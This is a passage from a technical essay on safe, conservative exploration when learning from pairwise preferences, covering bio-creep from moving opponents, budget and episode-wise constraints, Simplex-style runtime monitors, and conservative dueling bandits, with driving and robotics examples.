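SE-POPO's largest gain is on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an outside judge. Chen, Chen and colleagues consider such benchmarks a poor guide, because in practice the same people would judge the model in training and in testing. On the measures they prefer, SE-POPO leads DPO by about one percentage point. SE-POPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 were slightly longer than DPO's, and both were about twice as long as the starting model's.

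These results provide little evidence about the staged replacement of the sampler. The implementation draws both responses from the latest model, as do DPO and XPO, so the comparison tests the exploration bonuses. An ablation with iterative DPO is more relevant. It compared drawing both responses from the previous round's model with always drawing the second response from the initial model.

After two rounds, the win rates were almost equal, at 86.95 per cent with the moving opponent and 86.83 per cent with the initial model. After three, they were 91.24 and 89.44 per cent. The average rewards differed much more, but the paper's table seems to have swapped the two third-round values. It lists −0.02 for training against the initial model and −2.63 for training against the moving opponent, which contradicts both the paper's description of the result and its main table, where ordinary DPO has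 a reward of −0.02 after three rounds. With the values swapped back, the reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 with the moving opponent and only from −4.09 to −2.63 with the initial model.

On that reading, the ablation fits the theory well, because the win rates differ by less than two points while the rewards differ by 2.6. But this is a single comparison on one base model. The same preference model also supplied the training labels and scored the results, so some of the extra reward may come from learning its quirks.

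### The new opponent is not the approved one

When a company replaces the approved controller as the opponent with an experimental one, both drives in each comparison come from experimental controllers, so the new labels are no longer direct evidence of whether the learner is better than the approved controller. In the practical version of SE-POPO, the anchor, which limits how far the model can move in one round, is also replaced by the latest model after every round. Neither the opponent nor the anchor then keeps the final model tied to the original.

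Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose the company replaces its controller ten times, and each new version wins 48 per cent of comparisons with the one before. If each controller has a fixed reward and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, each replacement adds ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.08 to the log-odds of beating the original. After ten replacements the log-odds are −0.80, so the latest controller beats the original only 31 per cent of the time. If each version won 45 per cent of comparisons with the one before, the latest would beat the original 12 per cent of the time.

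A company might accept such versions deliberately, perhaps because each is cheaper to run and the company's rules allow a small loss. It might also accept them by accident. A controller with a true win probability of 48 per cent wins at least half of 400 comparisons about 23 per cent of the time, so a team that submits many candidates will get some through.

Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A trial may only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and a series of such trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable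 if it improved one measure and lost no more than five percentage points on the other.

In the first simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures switched roles with each update. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Testing each update only against the latest approved version let both measures fall well below their starting values.

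Testing only against the first version had the opposite weakness. In a second simulation, the proposed updates improved for fifteen steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The policy that tested only against the first version had the worst error rate and average performance, and behaved almost as if it approved everything. A weak reference should produce this result, because software that has improved a great deal can lose much of the gain and still pass.

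### Keeping more than one standard

The simplest remedy is to train against a moving opponent but keep the approved controller as a second, permanent comparison. Before each replacement, the company freezes the candidate and compares it with both. The permanent comparison catches accumulated drift even when each loss is too small to detect. If a candidate wins 48 per cent of comparisons against its predecessor, it takes about 2,500 comparisons to distinguish that from a tie by two standard errors. After five such steps, the candidate wins 40 per cent against the original, and about 100 comparisons are enough. After ten, about 24 are enough.

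Comparing each new controller only with the original can miss the loss of later improvements. If the company replaces a controller that scores 6 more than the original with one that scores 3 more, the new one still wins 95 per cent of comparisons with the original, but it would win only 5 per cent against its predecessor. The company needs to compare new controllers with a recent one to detect this loss, and with the original to detect slow drift.

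A stricter rule is to replace the opponent only when the candidate is demonstrably better, which with 400 comparisons and a 5 per cent error rate means at least 217 wins. A controller that truly wins 48 per cent of comparisons would pass less than 1 per cent of the time, but one that truly wins 55 per cent would pass only about 64 per cent of the time. The company would therefore reject many real improvements or pay for more labels.

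Feng and colleagues propose testing each update against every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stopping at the first failure. Because the order is fixed in advance, the chance of a false approval does not grow with the number of versions. A separate limit caps the expected number of bad approvals over a period, and in the simulations it was 0.2 within a window of 15 time steps. This policy controlled the drift in the first simulation without greatly reducing the approval of good updates. The evidence applies to driving only by analogy, because the software's accuracy could be checked against known diagnoses and the simulated patient population did not change.

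Old opponents also help measure how much the learner has improved. Suppose a controller is worth 6 more than the original, and the company has kept two earlier versions worth 2 and 4 more. The company can estimate the three steps of 2 separately and add them. For the same precision, this takes about a fifth as many labels as comparing the newest controller with the original directly.

Adding up the steps works only if a single reward scale explains all the results. In the earlier cycle of three controllers, replacing X with Z and then Z with Y looks like two improvements, but Y wins only 44 per cent of its comparisons with X. Comparing Y directly with the original, X, would reveal this, but comparisons between neighbouring versions would not, however many were made.

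## Why low regret does not keep the learner as good as the reference

Comparing a finished candidate with the original controller can show whether the candidate is good enough to adopt, but it doesn't protect passengers during training, when the learner runs untested controllers. Low regret doesn't protect them either, because regret can grow slowly even if the learner does worse than the reference for hundreds of episodes.

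### How far below the reference the learner can fall

The reference wins half of its comparisons with another run of itself. The learner's total shortfall below that standard after k episodes is

(½ − L(π₁)) + (½ − L(π₂)) + … + (½ − L(π_k)) = Regret(k) − k·g,

where g = L* − ½ is the best policy's margin over the reference. Suppose regret is at most C√k after every number of episodes k. The shortfall is then at most C√k − gk, which peaks at C²/(4g) in episode C²/(4g²) and returns to zero by episode C²/g².

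Let C = 5, and suppose the best driving controller would win 70 per cent of its comparisons with the approved one, so that g = 0.2. The permitted shortfall peaks at about 31 near episode 156 and falls to zero at episode 625. The approved controller would win about 78 of 156 comparisons with itself, but the learner could win only 47 and still satisfy the bound. The learner could even lose all of its first 51 comparisons, every one of them by crashing, because these losses add 51 × 0.7 = 35.7 to the regret, just under the limit of 5√51 ≈ 35.71.

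The better the reference, the larger the permitted shortfall, as the following values for C = 5 show.

| Best controller's win probability | Largest shortfall | Reached at episode | Made good by episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 31 | 156 | 625 |
| 60% | 63 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 52% | 313 | 15,625 | 62,500 |

If no policy beats the reference, g is zero and the learner never has to make up the shortfall.

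The assumption that the bound holds at every k also matters. If it holds only at the planned end of training, after 10,000 episodes, regret may reach 500 at any time. The learner could then lose its first 714 comparisons and run the best controller from then on. C may also be much larger than 5. In Shi and colleagues' bound for unknown dynamics, C is at least 20 for a drive with 20 decisions, even with a single feature and constant factors ignored. With C at 20, the permitted shortfall peaks at 500 and may last for 10,000 drives.

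These figures are upper limits, so a real algorithm may do better. But RL-MSIP, the algorithm of Shi and colleagues, has no rule for returning to the reference after a run of losses. Later gains offset the losses in the total, but a good six-hundredth drive does not help a passenger who was hurt on the twentieth.

### Earning a budget for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a minimum standard to the multi-armed bandit, where the learner sees numerical rewards. Their example is a company that wants to improve its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its current revenue at any point. One option is the default, with mean reward r₀. If r(s) is the mean reward of the option chosen in round s, the conservative constraint is

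r(1) + r(2) + … + r(t) ≥ (1 − α)·t·r₀ for every round t.

For the website, α is 0.1. The budget is the left side minus the right side, and it must never become negative. Each round that uses the default adds αr₀ to the budget, and each round that uses an option worth less than (1 − α)r₀ reduces it.

The values of the other options are uncertain, so the learner has to use the lowest values consistent with the data. If r₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, each default round adds 0.05 to the learner's margin over the required reward. An untried option might give no reward, which would reduce that margin by 0.45, so the learner has to run the default nine times before its first experiment.

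The obvious strategy, BudgetFirst, runs the default until the budget covers all the regret that a standard algorithm could later incur. This multiplies the worst-case regret by about 1/(αr₀), or 20 in the example. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, alternates between saving and spending. In each round it finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound, then calculates a lower bound on what the budget would be after trying it. If the result is negative, it runs the default instead. With A alternatives and T rounds, its regret is at most of order

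√(AT) + A/(αr₀),

ignoring logarithmic factors. For four alternatives and a million rounds, this is 2,000 + 80, compared with 40,000 for BudgetFirst. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the added term in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only in the last round. If an adversary may choose the rewards, the added term in their bound grows to A/(αr₀)², and they leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

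In simulations, the learner chose among a default worth 0.5, one option worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4. With α = 0.1, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of the unconstrained algorithm. Unbalanced MOSS, an existing method, also had low regret, but it is designed to meet the constraint only at the end and broke it in the early rounds.

### From single choices to policies

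In a Markov decision process, the learner's choices also affect which states it reaches, so the minimum standard is harder to define. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) consider four definitions for a system that runs continuously without returning to a start state, such as a robotaxi that never goes back to its depot.

One way to score the learner is to add up the long-run average rewards of the policies it runs, but this sum can be high even when the actual rewards are low. For example, a policy that sends the taxi to a busy district an hour away may have a high long-run average, but if the learner abandons it after ten minutes, the company has paid for the journey and earned nothing.

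We could avoid this problem by comparing the rewards the learner actually collects with those the reference would have collected. But no learner could meet that standard, because even the best policy would sometimes fail it through bad luck with traffic. An allowance for luck would have to grow as √t, so the permitted loss would keep growing too.

A third definition averages over luck by comparing the learner's expected total reward with the reference's. The expectation covers every way training might have gone, including the policies the learner would have chosen after different observations. The learner trains only once, so it cannot estimate this average from its data. It could simulate its own training in an estimated model, but the error would grow with the length of the simulation.

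The definition that Garcelon and colleagues adopt takes the sequence of policies actually chosen as given and compares its expected reward with that of running the reference for the same time. This removes the effect of luck with traffic and requires only estimates of policies the learner has run. Because the sequence itself depends on chance, the condition has to hold with high probability, not with certainty.

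If every episode begins in the same state, the condition becomes much simpler:

V(π₁) + V(π₂) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − α)·k·V(π₀) for every k.

Episodes also make running the reference a reliable way to add to the budget. Without them, a robotaxi that has reached a remote suburb under an experimental policy may earn little for a while even after the reference takes over, so the budget may not grow right away. Returning the car to the start before each drive avoids this problem.

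Suppose the approved controller is worth 10 per drive and α is 0.1, so the learner must average at least 9 per drive. Each drive with the approved controller adds 1 to the budget. If the data show only that an experimental controller is worth at least 4, one drive with it could use up 9 − 4 = 5, and the learner must have built up that much first. The reference policy serves as a fallback, and the learner decides before each drive whether to use it.

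The fraction 1 − α is meaningful only if a reward of zero is meaningful. If the company added 90 to the reward of every drive, the approved controller's value would rise from 10 to 100 and the permitted loss per drive from 1 to 10, even though the driving had not changed. Paired comparisons cannot determine this constant, so a learner trained only on preferences needs a different form of the constraint.

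### What the constraint costs and what it prevents

For episodic problems, Garcelon and colleagues add the constraint to UCB-VI, a standard optimistic algorithm. They prove that the number of episodes in which the learner must run the reference grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes K, so regret still grows as √K. The constraint adds regret proportional to 1/(αr(Δ + αr)), where r is the reference's value and Δ is its gap to the best policy. If the reference is almost optimal, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 makes this added regret about 100 times larger.

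In continuous operation, regret still grows as the square root of time, but the time spent running the reference may grow at the same rate. The bound also depends on the longest expected time any policy could take to get from one state to another, because the learner has to be pessimistic about every policy it has run. Garcelon and colleagues don't know whether this dependence can be avoided.

The experiments compare learners with and without the constraint. In a maintenance problem with 121 states, a nearly optimal reference earned an average of 0.82 per step, compared with 0.89 for the best policy. With α = 0.001, the unconstrained learner violated the constraint 53 per cent of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. The constrained learner never violated it but explored more slowly. In an inventory problem, the constrained learner also never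 violated the constraint. Its regret initially grew as fast as the reference's because it was running the reference to build up a budget.

The episodic experiment used a three-by-four grid with a goal, a pit and ten steps per episode. With α = 0.05, the unconstrained learner violated the standard 83 per cent of the time in the first 300 of about 3,000 episodes. The theory gives little guidance for an experiment this small, because its bound on the number of reference episodes is proportional to H⁵S²A, which is about 58 million with four possible moves.

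The constraint also limits the damage when a learner can't find a good policy. Azize and Gaizi (2021), in *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, ran a learner on the inventory problem with linear policies, although the best policy orders stock only below a threshold. Its regret grew linearly and faster than the reference's. With the constraint and α = 0.1, the same learner stayed close to the reference over 10,000 steps, though it didn't learn much. Azize and Gaizi also describe a looser version that checks the total only at regular intervals, which lets the learner count reference runs that it could still make before the next check.

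These algorithms need a lower bound on the value of a new policy before they run it. Garcelon and colleagues get this bound from a model of the dynamics, which is practical mainly for small problems. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, 2023) reweight past trajectories by how likely the new policy is to produce them. Their method also works with continuous states and actions, and the added regret from running the reference is again logarithmic in the number of episodes. However, the method requires the new policy to behave enough like the mixture of past policies for the old trajectories to be informative.

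### A standard for every episode

A budget lets good episodes make up for bad ones. If the approved controller earns 1 per drive and the company must keep its total at or above 90 per cent of what that controller would have earned, then after 900 drives with it the company can run a controller that earns nothing for 100 drives in a row. The constraint holds throughout, because the total of 900 is still 90 per cent of the 1,000 that the reference would have earned.

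*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires that, with high probability, V(π_k) ≥ γ in every episode k, where γ is the reference's value minus a margin κ. Good earlier episodes can't make up for a bad one under this constraint, so the learner has to control the risk within each episode.

Their algorithm, StepMix, does this by letting the reference handle part of the episode:

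1. It calculates an optimistic policy from the data so far.
2. It forms H + 1 candidates. Candidate h follows the reference for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that.
3. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the value of each candidate and finds the smallest h whose bound is at least γ.
4. If h is zero, it runs the optimistic policy alone. Otherwise, it randomises between the two policies at step h, with the probabilities chosen so that the lower bound is exactly γ.
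5. If no candidate passes, it runs the reference.

On a drive with 20 decisions, the approved controller might at first make all of them, then the first 15, then the first five. The learner can then test a new policy on the last decisions of the drive while the risk is still small. As its estimates improve, it lets the new policy take over earlier.

A simpler version, EpsMix, picks one policy at random for the whole episode. If the lower bound is 10 for the reference and 4 for the optimistic policy, and γ is 9, it runs the optimistic policy with probability 1/6. The expected value is then at least 9, but only when averaged over the random choice. In the one episode in six that uses the optimistic policy, the expected value may be as low as 4, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this makes EpsMix less conservative.

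The regret of either algorithm is at most of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SA·Δ₀·(1/κ² + S/κ),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δ₀ is the gap between the reference and the best policy. The first term is the best possible rate without a constraint, and the others don't grow in proportion to any power of K. Li and colleagues say that the added cost matches a known lower bound up to a constant. The main parts of the two expressions in fact differ by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/κ. If the reference is worth 10, the best policy 15 and the floor is 9, this factor is 6.

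The guarantee requires a reference that is better than the floor by some margin κ. If κ is zero, the learner has no room to experiment, and halving a small κ roughly quadruples the cost. The learner doesn't need to know the reference's exact value, but it does need the policy itself. Li and colleagues show that enough recorded data from an unknown safe policy can replace access to the policy. This takes on the order of H⁵SA trajectories divided by the square of half the margin. For 20 steps, 100 states, five actions and a margin of 2, that is 1.6 billion trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

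In small random problems with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix and EpsMix converged to the best policy without violating the floor, while an unconstrained algorithm violated it early on. Li and colleagues also compared their methods with two earlier algorithms for general constraints, DOPE and OptPess-LP. DOPE stopped following the reference sooner but had much higher regret. OptPess-LP ran the reference for the entire experiment, so it never violated the floor but learned nothing useful.

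### A good average can include a crash

Li and colleagues motivate their constraint with a robot that should not damage itself while learning to walk. But the constraint applies to V(π_k), which is an average over all the ways an episode might go, so it rules out policies that are bad on average without preventing bad outcomes in individual episodes. Suppose an ordinary drive is worth 10 and a crash is worth 0. A controller that crashes on one drive in twenty has a value of 9.5, so it satisfies a floor of 9 in every episode, including those in which it crashes.

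Giving crashes a very low reward would make the constraint stricter. If a crash had a reward of −1,000, the floor of 9 would allow at most about one crash in 1,000 drives, and the learner would need a lot of data to show that crashes are that rare. Even then, a decision made before the drive cannot help once the car is heading for a cyclist. StepMix changes policies during an episode, but it switches from the reference to the experimental policy, and a rescue would require the reference to take over.

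### Taking over before it is too late

Engineers use a different kind of fallback when single events matter. Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller runs. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, and some now use it for controllers based on deep learning.

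The safe controller does not have to do the same job as the advanced one. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), this asymmetry is fundamental to the design. A driving system's safe controller might only be able to slow down, stay in its lane and stop.

The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still recover. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. If the experimental controller brings that car within 40 metres of a stationary lorry at that speed, even a perfect braking system can't prevent the collision. At ten decisions a second, the car travels 3 metres between decisions, so the monitor has to intervene about 59 metres from the lorry, before anything has gone wrong.

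For each proposed action, the monitor therefore has to predict the next state and check whether the safe controller could recover from it. The states from which the safe controller can provably recover make up its safe region of attraction. If the calculated region is too large, the monitor may intervene too late, but if it is too small, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily and gives the advanced controller little chance to work or learn.

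In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculate safe regions of attraction for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. Before deployment, they first find a small region around the path in which the safe controller provably brings the robot back, whatever the path's curvature. They then divide all possible position and heading errors into cells. For each cell, they calculate a tube containing every trajectory that could start there. If the tube stays within one metre of the path and enters the small region in time, the cell is safe. If not, they split the cell and try again, up to a fixed depth.

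They repeat this for different ranges of curvature, because an error the controller can correct on one bend may be too large on another. While the robot is moving, the monitor uses only the cells that are safe for all the curvatures the robot may soon meet. This gives a region at least as large as one that must be safe on every possible bend. The robot has several safe controllers, and the monitor lets the learned controller act if any of them could recover from the predicted state. The monitor returns control to the learned controller only after the robot is well inside the small region, which stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly at the boundary.

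Jäger and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a physical robot. It kept the robot within the limit when they injected faults, and it also protected the robot during a run with a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The monitor's check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control decisions. But the proof applies to a mathematical model of the robot. If the robot moves exactly as the model predicts, the monitor only needs to look one step ahead. For cases where it doesn't, they used a more realistic simulator to work out how far ahead the monitor had to look, and the hardware tests gave a similar result.

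Other methods intervene without handing over control completely. A safety filter, or shield, changes or rejects individual actions but leaves the advanced controller in charge. Jäger and colleagues note that a common type of filter must solve an optimisation problem at each step and can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region. Blending both controllers' commands gives smoother motion, but the commands may cancel out, as when one controller steers left around an obstacle, the other steers right, and the average goes straight ahead.

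A company's approved driving controller may not be a safe controller in this sense, because its record covers only the situations it gets into by itself. If it always keeps a long distance from the car in front, millions of drives may contain no evidence about what it does at 30 metres per second with a gap of five metres. An experimental controller could hand over control in that situation. The same applies to a pretrained model or a heuristic. Before using any of them as a fallback within an episode, the company would have to establish which situations that fallback can recover from.

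A fallback within the episode also changes what the judge compares. If the safe controller takes over three times during a drive, the judge's label reflects both controllers. A learner that credits the result to the experimental controller alone will overrate it, perhaps most of all when the safe controller had to take over. The theory allows policies that depend on the history of the episode, so we can treat the combination as the policy π_k. The win rate then applies only to a car that keeps the same monitor and safe controller after training.

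## Keeping to the reference's standard when only preferences are seen

A learner needs a lower bound on the reward from each experiment to maintain the budget that the conservative constraint requires. Comparisons don't provide this bound because they don't determine the level of reward.

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies this problem for single choices. In each round, the learner receives a set of items described by features, such as search results or answers to a question. It shows two of them to a user, who picks one according to the Bradley–Terry model. One item in every set is the baseline, the one a trusted existing system would have shown. Regret is the gap between the hidden reward of the best item and the average hidden reward of the two items shown.

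### A safety test that stays pessimistic

The budget test they try to carry over comes from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016), where rewards are visible and linear in known features. Like Wu and colleagues' Conservative UCB, its algorithm, CLUCB, experiments only if a pessimistic estimate of total reward meets the constraint. This estimate adds the known rewards from the baseline rounds to the lowest total reward that the confidence set allows for all the experiments, including the proposed one. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the true total, and CLUCB eventually stops needing the baseline.

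When the learner sees only comparisons, the pessimistic total may never approach the true one. Deb and colleagues prove this with a two-dimensional example. Each round offers two items with features (1, u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. For α = 0.1, the hidden reward is 0.5 + 0.225u. The baseline is always the item with the smaller u, which is the worse of the two, so the learner cannot do worse than the baseline whatever it shows.

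The learner has to estimate the weights 0.5 and 0.225 from comparisons. The first feature is 1 for both items, so it cancels, and the labels depend only on the second weight. A false model with weights 0 and 0.225 therefore predicts every label as well as the true model. The fitting method penalizes large weights, so it estimates the first weight as 0, and the false model stays in the confidence set as long as the true one does.

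Under the false model, an experiment earns at most 0.225, but the constraint requires at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 per round. Each experiment therefore appears to use up at least 0.225 of the budget. A baseline round adds at most 0.1 × 0.725 = 0.0725, so the learner has to run the baseline at least three times for every experiment, however much data it has.

The published proof uses looser bounds and shows that at least 45 per cent of rounds go to the baseline, so with high probability regret grows by at least 0.0014 per round. This loss is small, but it never shrinks, so total regret is proportional to the number of rounds T. The caution also adds no safety here, since every possible pair was safe.

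The result applies only to the unchanged test. Deb and colleagues point out that a learner that knows the baseline's rewards could estimate how much each experiment differs from the baseline in the same round. The unknown constant cancels in that difference, and the test works again. But the learner still needs the baseline's reward level from some other source.

### A score that needs no reward level

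The constraint in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* avoids reward levels by giving each item a score, which is its chance of beating the best item in the same round:

s(x) = σ(f(x) − f(x*)),

where f is the hidden reward and x* is the best item. The best item scores ½ and no item scores more. If the learner shows items x_i and y_i in round i, and b_i is the baseline item, the constraint is

max(s(x₁), s(y₁)) + … + max(s(x_t), s(y_t)) ≥ (1 − α)(s(b₁) + … + s(b_t)) for every t.

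Only the better of the two items shown counts. If the baseline is always 1 below the best item, it scores 0.269, and with α = 0.1 the better item must score at least 0.242 on average.

A score cannot fall below 0, so, like a win probability, it doesn't reflect how bad a terrible item is. In this example, each baseline round adds 0.027 to the budget. Nine of them add enough to allow a round in which both items are terrible, whether those items are 10 or 1,000 below the best.

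### Candidate pairs and informative fallbacks

For rewards that are linear in d features, Deb and colleagues propose MaxInP-BC, which adds a safety budget to the earlier algorithm MaxInP (Maximum-Informative-Pair). In each round it does the following.

1. It fits the feature weights to all past comparisons and builds a confidence set around them.
2. It discards every item that is worse than some other item under all the weights in the set. The remaining items are "promising".
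3. It picks the two promising items whose difference in reward is most uncertain. These are the candidate pair.
4. It calculates a certificate c, which is an upper bound on how far any promising item can be below the best item.
5. If the budget would stay at or above zero, it shows the candidate pair. Otherwise, it shows the baseline with a partner.

With high probability, the best item is promising. When it is, the gap between it and any other promising item is no more uncertain than the gap within the candidate pair, because the candidate pair is the most uncertain pair of promising items. This lets the learner get c from differences alone.

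The logistic curve has a slope of at most ¼, so an item within c of the best scores at least ½ − c/4. Showing the candidate pair therefore changes the budget by

½ − c/4 − (1 − α)s(b).

If the baseline scores 0.269 and α is 0.1, a certificate of c = 0.4 adds 0.158 to the budget, and c = 2 subtracts 0.242. The straight-line bound is too conservative when c is large. At c = 4, the algorithm subtracts 0.742, although no pair can reduce the budget by more than 0.242. If it used the logistic curve itself, it would subtract 0.224, and nine fallback rounds would restore the budget instead of 28.

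The constraint counts only the better item in each pair, so any pair that contains the baseline is safe. When MaxInP-BC falls back on the baseline, it therefore pairs it with the promising item whose difference from the baseline is most uncertain. Pairing the baseline with itself would also grow the budget, but the label would be random, so the learner would be just as uncertain when it next experimented.

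This fallback is at least half as informative as the pair the learner rejected. If that pair is A and B, the uncertainty about A against B is at most the uncertainty about A against the baseline plus the uncertainty about B against the baseline. So at least one of the two comparisons with the baseline has at least half the uncertainty of A against B. The label from a fallback round helps shrink later certificates, so the learner needs fewer fallbacks.

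### What the guarantee costs

With high probability, MaxInP-BC satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret is at most of order

d√T/κ + Δd²/(κ²α²s²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here κ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences, Δ is the largest gap between the baseline and the best item, and s is the baseline's lowest possible score. The paper's abstract gives the first term as d√(T/κ), which is smaller than what the theorem proves.

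The second term doesn't grow with T because the learner uses the fallback only a limited number of times. After t rounds, the certificates add up to about √t. Each round adds at least αs before the algorithm subtracts the certificates, so the total added grows at least in proportion to t and eventually exceeds their sum.

However, this fixed term can be very large. Suppose there are ten features, α is 0.1, rewards differ by at most 1, and the baseline may be as much as 1 below the best item. The term is then about 3.6 million, ignoring constants, so the bound is uninformative until T is in the millions. If rewards can differ by up to 4, the term is about 440 million. Halving α makes the term four times larger.

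The learner needs to know only Δ, which determines s, and not the baseline's exact score in each round. The same bounds hold if it assumes a score of ½ when it works out how much the constraint requires and a score of s when it credits a fallback.

### Rewards that are not linear

Deb and colleagues also give an algorithm for more general rewards, BTIGW-BC. It works with any online regression method that, in total, predicts comparisons almost as well as the best function in some class. The algorithm picks every item except the apparent best with probability 1/(K + γ·gap), where K is the number of items and the gap is how much worse the item seems than the apparent best. The apparent best gets the remaining probability, and γ controls how strongly the choice favours items that look good. The algorithm forms a candidate pair from two independent draws, and a fallback pair from the baseline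 and one draw.

Accurate predictions of the labels would not be enough to make this safe. Suppose two items each have a 0.25 chance of beating the best item, but the model puts both chances at 0.40. If the learner only compares these two items with each other, each wins with probability 0.5, as the model predicts, so the learner never detects the error.

BTIGW-BC therefore relies on an upper limit on total regret instead of predicted scores. This limit follows from its sampling rule and the accuracy of the regression method. The algorithm shows a candidate pair only if its credits, including those for the new pair, are at least a quarter of the limit. With high probability it satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret grows more slowly than T if the regression method's excess error does.

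### How the algorithms performed

The experiments ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems. In the linear case, each round offered 50 items with ten features, 14 per cent of the items were better than the baseline, and α was 0.05. The safety ratio is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's, so the constraint requires it to be at least 0.95.

Without the constraint, MaxInP's average safety ratio fell to 0.839 and stayed below 0.95 for roughly the first 100 rounds. The average for MaxInP-BC never fell below 0.991, but its regret was 1.39 times that of MaxInP. Always choosing the baseline led to 3.5 times as much regret as MaxInP-BC. The constraint therefore mainly protected the first one per cent of users, and the learner was more cautious than it needed to be.

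For general rewards, with 40 items and a stricter α of 0.02, the unconstrained algorithm started at 0.862 and stayed below the required 0.98 for about 190 rounds. BTIGW-BC stayed at or above 1.014 but had 2.69 times the regret. When α was 0.05 or more, or when each round offered only ten items, BTIGW-BC did at least as well as the unconstrained algorithm.

These results do not test the theorems. Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms' constants on separate runs and acknowledge that the tuned values fall outside the theory. For MaxInP-BC, the tuned confidence width was 5 per cent of the theoretical one. The safety ratios are also averages over 50 runs, so individual runs may have had lower ratios. The labels came from simulated users who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and real users may not.

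### What the better-of-two rule protects

In the protocol of Shi and colleagues, the reference policy π₀ runs in every episode, so every pair of drives includes one by the reference. If the driving company scored each pair by the better-of-two rule, the constraint would always hold, even with α = 0 and even if the learner's controller crashed on every drive it made.

The rule makes more sense for a user who sees two answers and uses one of them. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) studies an older form of the same idea, weak regret, which is zero in any round where at least one of the two options is the best one. It suits a food-delivery app, where customers lose nothing as long as their favourite restaurant is among the suggestions. For a search engine that interleaves two rankings, Chen and Frazier consider strong regret more appropriate, because the user sees results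 from both. Strong regret is zero only if both options are the best one.

The Winner Stays algorithm keeps the winner of each contest and matches it with the next option. If one option beats every other more often than not, the expected total weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long the algorithm runs. The limit grows with the square of the number of options, or more slowly if the options have a consistent order. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) gives a limit that grows in proportion to the number of options.

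But Winner Stays never drops the bad options. Even after settling on the best one, it keeps comparing that option with each of the others in turn. If the options were driving controllers, Winner Stays would keep putting the worst one back on the road, and this would add nothing to its weak regret.

Even for users who choose between answers, the rule overstates the protection because it counts the better answer as if the user always picked it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when one answer is worth 1 more than the other, the user picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time. A harmful answer may also do damage as soon as someone reads it.

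### When both runs happen in the world

Robotics researchers often have to run both of the options they compare. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, tune robot controllers by trying different settings and asking a person which run was better. In their simulated tests, about half of all possible settings counted as crashes. Pairing each new setting with the best one so far did not make the new setting safer, since 30 per cent of experiments crashed when a standard algorithm did this, compared with 18 per cent when both settings were new.

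Menn and colleagues' remedy is to let the user report crashes separately. The algorithm then records each crashed run as having lost to every successful one, which steers it away from similar settings. When each comparison was with the best setting so far, crashes fell from 30 to 11 per cent, and final performance improved slightly. In a hardware test in which a motor had to swing a pendulum upright, failures fell from eight to four in 20 runs, and from eight to six with a weight attached. These are small samples, and the researchers note that the method doesn't guarantee safety.

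In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) worked with people in a powered exoskeleton, who have to walk with every gait they compare. After each trial, the user compares the gait with the previous one and places it in a category such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". The algorithm avoids gaits predicted to fall in the worst category, but allows occasional mistakes.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents a stricter method, which requires every setting it tries to be safe with high probability. The method starts from a few safe settings and measures safety with separate numerical signals. It tries a new setting only when measurements from similar ones show that the new one should stay above the safety threshold. After mapping the safe region, it can use comparisons to find the best setting there. Sui and colleagues applied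 the method to spinal cord stimulation for patients with spinal injuries.

A crash report, a category and a safety measurement all give information about absolute level, which comparisons don't. The driving company could get similar information by recording collisions, hard braking and the distance to cyclists.

### Counting only the learner's drives

To protect passengers in the experimental car, a constraint has to count the learner's policy and leave out the reference's. Since the reference wins half of its comparisons with another run of itself, the company could require

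L(π₁) + L(π₂) + … + L(π_k) ≥ (1 − α)·k/2 for every k,

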